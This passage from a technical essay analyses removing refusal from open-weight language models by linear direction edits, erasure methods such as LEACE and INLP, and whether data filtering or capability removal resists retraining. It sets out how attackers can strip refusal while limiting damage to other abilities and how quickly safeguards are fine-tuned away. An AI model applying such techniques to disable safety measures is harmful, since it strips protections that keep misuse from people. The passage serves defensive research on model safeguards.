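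To see why, take a linear score that averages 1 for chemistry requests and 0 for all others. Guarding harmfulness within each class means that these averages are the same for harmful and harmless requests. With the base rates above, the score then averages 0.7 over all harmful requests and 0.2 over all harmless ones. But guarding harmfulness over the whole population requires those two averages to be equal. In general they differ by

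(difference in base rates) × (difference in average score between the task classes)

which is zero only if the task and the attribute are unrelated or the score has stopped distinguishing the task classes.

An attacker who equalises the averages for harmful and harmless requests must therefore either lose the linear signal for chemistry or leave harmfulness linearly readable among requests of the same type. The second outcome is a problem for the attacker only if some part of the model uses that information to trigger refusal.

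He and colleagues measured how much performance was lost by removing an attribute, using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Erasure | Collapsed lung, linear classifier | Collapsed lung, MLP | Tube, among images with the same diagnosis |
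|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| Erasure within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

LEACE badly damaged the linear classifier but barely affected the MLP. It also made collapsed lungs with a tube harder for the linear classifier to detect than those without one. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which equalises the averages only among images with the same diagnosis. It recovered about three quarters of the performance the linear classifier had lost, and hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did.

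The association in this example is unusually strong. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four image models, the part of the loss that the theorem predicts averaged only 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers and less than 0.002 for MLPs. Among the third of pairs with the strongest association, the loss for linear classifiers was 0.031 to 0.039.

A chat model's later layers are nonlinear, which suggests that they would lose little when refusal is removed. However, the MLPs in these experiments trained on the edited representations and could adapt to them, whereas the later layers of an edited chat model keep their old weights. The actual loss could therefore be closer to that of the linear models.

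### Damage from overlapping directions

An eraser can damage a model's performance on a task even when the attribute is stored in its own coordinate. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trace this damage to the probes that many erasers use to find the attribute. In the example below, the sign of the first coordinate gives the task label and the sign of the second gives the attribute.

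| Task | Attribute | Representation | After projecting out the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| − | + | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| + | − | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe that uses only the second coordinate predicts the attribute perfectly. But an SVM maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, and weighting both coordinates equally increases that distance from 1 to 1.41, so training an SVM gives the direction (1, 1). Projecting out this direction maps the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the same point, so no classifier can then tell their task labels apart.

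The mean-difference direction does better here. If the four points are equally common, the average difference between the attribute classes is (0, 4), and removing it doesn't affect the task. The direction tilts only when the task and the attribute are associated. For example, if the first two rows are three times as common as the others, the difference becomes (1, 3). This gives some reason to expect the usual refusal edit to do less damage to other abilities than an edit based on a trained probe.

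Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute, so erasing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever the task and the attribute were correlated, its accuracy eventually fell to the level of random guessing. On two tasks using tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

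These classifiers stayed fixed during the erasure, as a chat model's later layers do after an edit. But INLP had removed many directions before accuracy collapsed, while the standard refusal edit removes only one. Kumar and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy after erasure doesn't prove that the model was using the erased attribute, because the eraser may have mistakenly removed information about the task.

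### How the cost grows as erasure goes deeper

Most studies report accuracy only after erasure has finished. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* erases the attribute in rounds and reports accuracy after each one. Each round trains a small network to make the representation less dependent on the attribute while preserving other information, then rearranges the result so that the information worth keeping is more prominent in the next round. Measuring accuracy both on the task and at predicting the attribute shows how the representation's usefulness changes as the attribute becomes better hidden.

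One experiment trained models to predict the sentiment of tweets, using dialect as a proxy for race. The researchers varied how strongly sentiment and dialect were linked. In the 80% version, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, while in the 50% version, half of each were. The table shows sentiment accuracy as erasure lowered the accuracy of predicting race.

| Race accuracy | 50% version | 60% version | 70% version | 80% version |
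|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were not linked, hiding race lowered performance by less than one point. In the 80% version, it lowered performance by almost 15 points, mostly in the later stages.

Zhao and Gordon's bound explains only part of this. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the base rates in the 80% version are 0.8 and 0.2, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.6 under full independence. A classifier could then be 70% accurate on tweets with that mix, well above the 57.8% in the table. The eraser had no sentiment labels in this experiment, so it couldn't selectively protect sentiment information. The researchers also think that skewed samples biased its estimate of how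 race and the representation were related.

The loss of accuracy also varied between language models. When the researchers erased gender from biographies, GPT-2 lost about as much occupation accuracy as BERT, but Llama 3.2 1B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost less. With occupation labels to guide the eraser, the DeepSeek model lost only a little accuracy, even when gender could be predicted no better than chance. The researchers attribute these differences to more capable models learning better-disentangled representations, which keep different properties more separate, so an eraser can change one without disturbing another.

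They take this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. They are probably right about the overlap, but better representations can't remove the minimum loss of performance that comes from real differences between occupations. If the same pattern holds for refusal, removing it may harm a model's other abilities less as models improve.

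### What happens to edited chat and reasoning models

Removing refusal from ordinary chat models barely changed most of the test scores that Arditi and colleagues measured, perhaps because activations vary little along the refusal direction. Some of the clearer losses, such as the one in Llama-3.1 8B's moral judgement, are in abilities an attacker doesn't need.

Reasoning models seem to lose more ability than ordinary chat models do. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four open-weight reasoning models. All four then complied with more harmful requests, though the edit worked less reliably than it does in chat models. The researchers also tested the models on three sets of harmless problems, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science and very hard reasoning tasks. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the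 original score.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate cleanly from general ability in these models. Some of the drops may be noise, since the mathematics test has only 30 questions, but noise alone is unlikely to have lowered so many scores.

It is less clear why the scores fell. The models may use the same directions for refusing and reasoning. Or the direction used in these tests may have included parts of ordinary reasoning, much as the probes in Kumar and colleagues' experiments included parts of the task. The direction was the average difference between chains of thought that end in refusal and ones that end in an answer, and these differ in many ways besides refusal.

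Long reasoning could also magnify the effect of a small disturbance. If an edit added a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, about 18% of otherwise correct 200-step solutions would fail. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove a random direction in the same way and run the same tests on ordinary chat models.

A loss of this size matters, but it is probably not a strong deterrent, because an attacker can keep the original model for ordinary work and use the edited copy only for requests that the original refuses.

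### Could a developer tie refusal to ability?

A developer who wanted removing refusal to damage the model's abilities more could try to increase either source of damage. Raising the statistical minimum would require tasks whose correct answers depend on harmfulness. Most useful tasks aren't like this, since an equation has the same solution whatever the person asking plans to do with it.

Topic is a partial exception, because it is correlated with harmfulness. A developer could train a model to refuse partly based on topic, so that deleting the refusal signal would also damage the model's understanding of the topic. But the model would then refuse many harmless requests from honest users, because topic only roughly predicted toxicity in Simai and colleagues' data. An attacker could also avoid much of the damage by equalising averages only within each topic, as He and colleagues did within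 each diagnosis.

The other option is to make refusal overlap with an ability inside the model. Suppose the later layers read one coordinate, c = h + m, where h is 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and m is a number between −3 and 3 that the model needs for arithmetic. Deleting c would remove both refusal and arithmetic.

But the overlap also makes the model worse at refusing. If it refuses whenever c is above 2, it refuses a harmless request with m = 3 and answers a harmful one with m = −3. To avoid these mistakes, the model needs some way to separate h from m, and the mechanism that does this is in the weights the attacker downloads. An attacker who finds it could remove h and keep m. A nonlinear separation might still stop someone who only uses linear edits. But this defence would depend on the same kind of hidden structure as the defences in the previous two sections.

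SEAM, one of the defences that Kuo and colleagues tested, already links safety to ability, but only when someone retrains the model, so linear edits bypassed it. A defence based on the overlap between refusal and ability would have to cover every easy way of removing refusal.

Overlap between refusal and a model's abilities could also harm people who don't intend any misuse. Hospitals or security researchers might adapt an open-weight model to refuse fewer legitimate questions, and if the overlap is large enough, this would make its other answers worse. Even in an unmodified model, a harmless question that resembles a harmful one could disturb the shared coordinate enough to spoil the answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. The user might not notice an error such as a wrong drug dose, though they would notice a mistaken refusal.

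## Does the information that remains determine how hard recovery is?

Fairness researchers judge an eraser by how much a probe can still learn about the erased attribute. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that measuring this remaining information before a model's release is not enough to guarantee that restoring or removing a behaviour will take some minimum amount of work.

### Evidence that information predicts recovery

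The best evidence for a link comes from a fairness study by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, using data altered to reduce gender bias. They then retrained only the model's final layer on the original data and measured how much bias came back.

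In the table, bias is the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in accuracy between women and men. Compression is a score that rises as gender becomes easier for a probe to learn.

| Training data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Examples repeated to balance the genders | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
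| Examples dropped to balance the genders | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples looked by far the most effective method before retraining, but retraining more than doubled the bias. A probe could have predicted this, because compression was only slightly lower than with unaltered data. Across all the runs, compression explained about 5% of the variation in this kind of bias before retraining and 30% afterwards, so it is a useful but rough indicator.

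A measure of information suits this experiment because the model was frozen, so the new final layer could use only what the representations already contained. Similarly, a vendor who receives cleaned vectors from a data owner can use only what the vectors contain, and if they are fully independent of gender, no amount of training will recover it. But someone with a model's weights can also retrain the layers that produce the representations, and the representations can then acquire information they lacked when the model was released.

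### Mutual information and recovery time

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the property Y, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the representation Z. If half of all requests are harmful, H(Y) is one bit. A representation that always identifies the harmful requests carries the whole bit, and one that is independent of harmfulness carries none. A probe gives a lower limit on this information. If its average log loss is 0.4 bits, the representation carries at least 0.6 bits.

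Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the number of training updates an attacker needs to reduce the average loss on the target task to a chosen level. This number depends on which parameters the attacker trains and how large each update is. A certificate based on information would be a formula that uses the measured information to calculate the minimum number of updates any attack of a stated kind would need.

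### One function, several training speeds

The time it takes to train the same model can vary greatly with how its parameters express it. Suppose a model outputs w·x, with w = 0 at release, and the attacker wants w = 1. The loss is ½(w − 1)², and each update subtracts 0.1 times the slope of the loss from w. The distance to 1 shrinks by 10% per update, so w reaches 0.9 after 22 updates.

If we write w as 3v and train v instead, the model's outputs at release are exactly the same as before, because v starts at 0. But any change in v changes w three times as much, and the loss is three times as steep in v, so each update moves w nine times as far. One update is then enough to reach 0.9. If w is v/3 instead, each update moves w a ninth as far, and recovery takes 207 updates.

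All three versions output zero for every input, so they reveal equally little about the right answer. Rosati and colleagues prove in general that mutual information stays the same when a model switches between parameters that express the same function. A certificate that depends only on information must therefore give every version the same number, which leads to a ceiling:

certified updates ≤ shortest recovery time among the equivalent versions

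In the example, the certificate can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one update, even though the other versions take 22 and 207. This limit would matter little if every equivalent version of a model were slow to recover.

A second construction shows that recovery can be fast even when a model's output carries no information about the answer. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the right answer be x itself. The model outputs ax, with a = 0 at release, so its output is always zero. The loss is ½(a − 1)² for both inputs, with a slope of −1 at a = 0. One update with a step size of 1 sets a to 1 and the loss to zero. No certificate that covers this model can therefore guarantee that recovery takes more than one update. Recovery is fast because the answer is already in the input, and the model only has to learn the weight that passes it to the output.

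When no information remains, recovery can be fast or can fail entirely, depending on the parameters. If the model outputs abx, its output is zero at both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (a, b) = (0, 0). One update again recovers the answer from (0, 1), but gradient descent never leaves (0, 0) because the gradient with respect to both parameters is zero there.

The researchers found a similar range in practice. They built 14 versions of a news-topic classifier on top of a small frozen language model, all giving identical outputs for every article. The median number of updates needed to reach 70% accuracy ranged from 1 to 306, and the slowest versions had not recovered after 500. Larger steps would exactly offset the slowdown in every version except one whose internal connection was zero, so the slow versions offer little protection.

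In another experiment, a small BERT model was trained to lose its ability to tell two news topics apart. A linear probe then found slightly less topic information in its final layer than in that of a randomly initialised model. Yet the scrubbed model recovered in about 250 updates on average, while the random one had not recovered after 1,000. One scrubbed model took 280 updates to recover, but an equivalent version of it took only 25.

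### The order of training

Recovery time can also change while the information in the weights stays fixed. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that is a single number, θ, which starts at zero. One training example is labelled +1 or −1, and all the others are labelled 0. Each update moves θ part of the way towards the current example's label.

Suppose there are five examples and each update moves θ half the distance to the current example's label. If the example labeled +1 comes last, θ ends at 0.5. If it comes first, θ rises to 0.5 and each of the other four examples then halves it, leaving 0.03125. An attacker then trains only on the example labeled +1, covering a tenth of the remaining distance per update, until the loss is at most 0.01.

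| Position of the unusual example | Final θ if its label is +1 | Information about its label | Updates to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.5 | 1 bit | 12 |
| Third | 0.125 | 1 bit | 18 |
| First | 0.03125 | 1 bit | 19 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 bits | 19 |

The sign of θ reveals the label perfectly wherever the example appears, so the weights always hold the full bit. But when the example comes first, recovery takes as long as if the model had never seen it. Information readable from the weights may therefore not make recovery any faster for an attacker.

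The example assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding would eventually erase a very small θ. The same tendency appeared in a test on a small language model, where recovery was usually faster when the target material came later in training. That test did not measure how much information the weights retained.

### Does filtering the training data slow recovery?

Developers can try to keep a capability out of a model by removing the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions, as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models scored much lower on these questions, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

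When the researchers trained these models further on related biology text, the models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens. The safeguards the researchers had added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 updates isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can cheaply run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power.

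Rosati and colleagues retrained the published models on the proxy questions. They also tested a version of each model that initially gave the same outputs but learned at a different speed.

| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
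| Filtered, faster version | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower version | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model's advantage on the training questions disappeared in its faster version, and slowing down the unfiltered model reversed the ranking. The researchers conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model is parameterised, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

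Their experiment is too small for such a broad conclusion. It used three runs per model, which differed only in question order, and stopped after 293 updates, about 3% as many as O'Brien and colleagues ran. It tested only 100 new questions, and on those the faster filtered model still finished six points behind the unfiltered one. The researchers also didn't report a faster version of the unfiltered model, although their own ceiling suggests comparing the fastest version of each. Filtering might still have an advantage in that comparison. The experiment does establish that a difference in recovery speed between two released models doesn't, by itself, show that removing information through filtering caused the difference.

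Other results suggest that filtering helps, but by less than the original comparison implied. In their earlier paper on slowing down training, Rosati and colleagues found that the filtered model reached only 47.6% accuracy on the biology questions after 510 updates at one learning rate, but passed 60% after about 126 updates at a higher rate. Nine other published defences, all applied to a different model, lasted 20 to 66 updates at that higher rate, so filtering lasted about twice as long as the best of them.

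Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report a larger effect from a method that exposes the model to the unwanted text. They trained models on a filtered corpus, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary updates, they gave one version an extra update that made it worse at predicting medical documents the filter had removed. At a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The version trained against the removed documents needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

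Only the more resistant model had seen the removed documents, so withholding data from a model is not the best way to make a subject slow to learn. But Glarou and Jaggi didn't measure information or test equivalent versions, and 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

A model's knowledge at release can also be a poor predictor of how quickly it will learn. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual tokens made training 7,000 times less compute-efficient on the unwanted subject. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter model, recovery took only about twice as much medical text after token filtering as after filtering whole documents.

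### What this means for refusal

A developer who certifies that a capability is gone because no probe can find it relies on the kind of guarantee that Rosati and colleagues ruled out. Testing only the model's answers gives even weaker evidence. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proves that information can remain along a direction in the hidden states yet hardly show in the outputs if the output layer barely responds to that direction. For example, if the signal along that direction is normally distributed and has three times the variance of the noise, the hidden states hold at least one bit of information.

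The same reasoning should apply to an attacker who has erased refusal, though this is an inference, because Rosati and colleagues studied capabilities, not refusal. Even if every probe for harmfulness failed on the edited model, the attacker could not conclude that refusal would be hard to retrain.

Experiments in which models lost refusal in other ways support this. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with a handful of safety examples after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safety example was enough even after fine-tuning on harmful data, regardless of how much harmful data was used. But neither study removed refusal with a linear edit. The ease of restoring refusal also matters to the attacker only if someone else later trains the edited copy.

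A model that has stopped refusing may be easier to retrain than one that has lost a capability, because refusing requires little specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Defenders also can't count on restoring refusal quickly just because harmfulness information survives a linear edit. The full bit of information in the training-order example didn't speed up recovery, so they would have to measure how quickly retraining restores refusal.

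### Removing the capability instead

Instead of protecting refusal, a developer could try to remove the model's ability to help with harmful requests. Whether the model refuses would then matter much less. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested ways to do this after training, in models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. The tests used harmless capabilities, such as geography, facts about films and programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. No method met all three criteria for success, which were removing the capability, withstanding attempts to recover it and leaving neighbouring skills intact.

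Some models retained facts that they would no longer output. Two models trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159 in the test. The researchers then had a much smaller model propose possible answers, and compared how strongly the refusing models favoured "Yes" over "No" for each. When the right answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for an unmodified model. This shows that the knowledge survived, but it would not have helped an attacker much. Over all 159 questions, the refusing models picked the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time.

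Programming ability was hard to remove by a controlled amount. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Broad edits like this often damaged the model's ability to write Bash, a related language, before they had removed enough of its Perl ability. All five runs that edited a single layer reached the target without exceeding the limits on side effects, but each of those models regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples.

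The measured recovery also depended on how precisely the weights were stored. Training usually keeps more digits than the released model does, so rounding can cancel a very small update. In the gentlest recovery test, 82% of the regained Perl performance disappeared at the lower precision. Larger updates survived rounding almost completely, so rounding is not a defence. But a developer who tests only small updates on a rounded model could mistake a rounding effect for resistance to recovery.

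Proud and Fram also tried to find the parameters or internal features responsible for a capability before deleting them. None of the four methods they tested clearly beat untargeted editing. In one case the edited models resisted recovery well, but so did several models in which they had edited random features, so resistance didn't show that the method had found the features responsible for the capability.

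They conclude that removing capabilities after training cannot yet, on its own, support a safety case for an open-weight model. Their experiments used small models and limited attacks, so better removal methods may exist, but stronger attacks might also recover more than theirs did.

A capability that is missing from the weights can return without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, largely prevented this. No combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.
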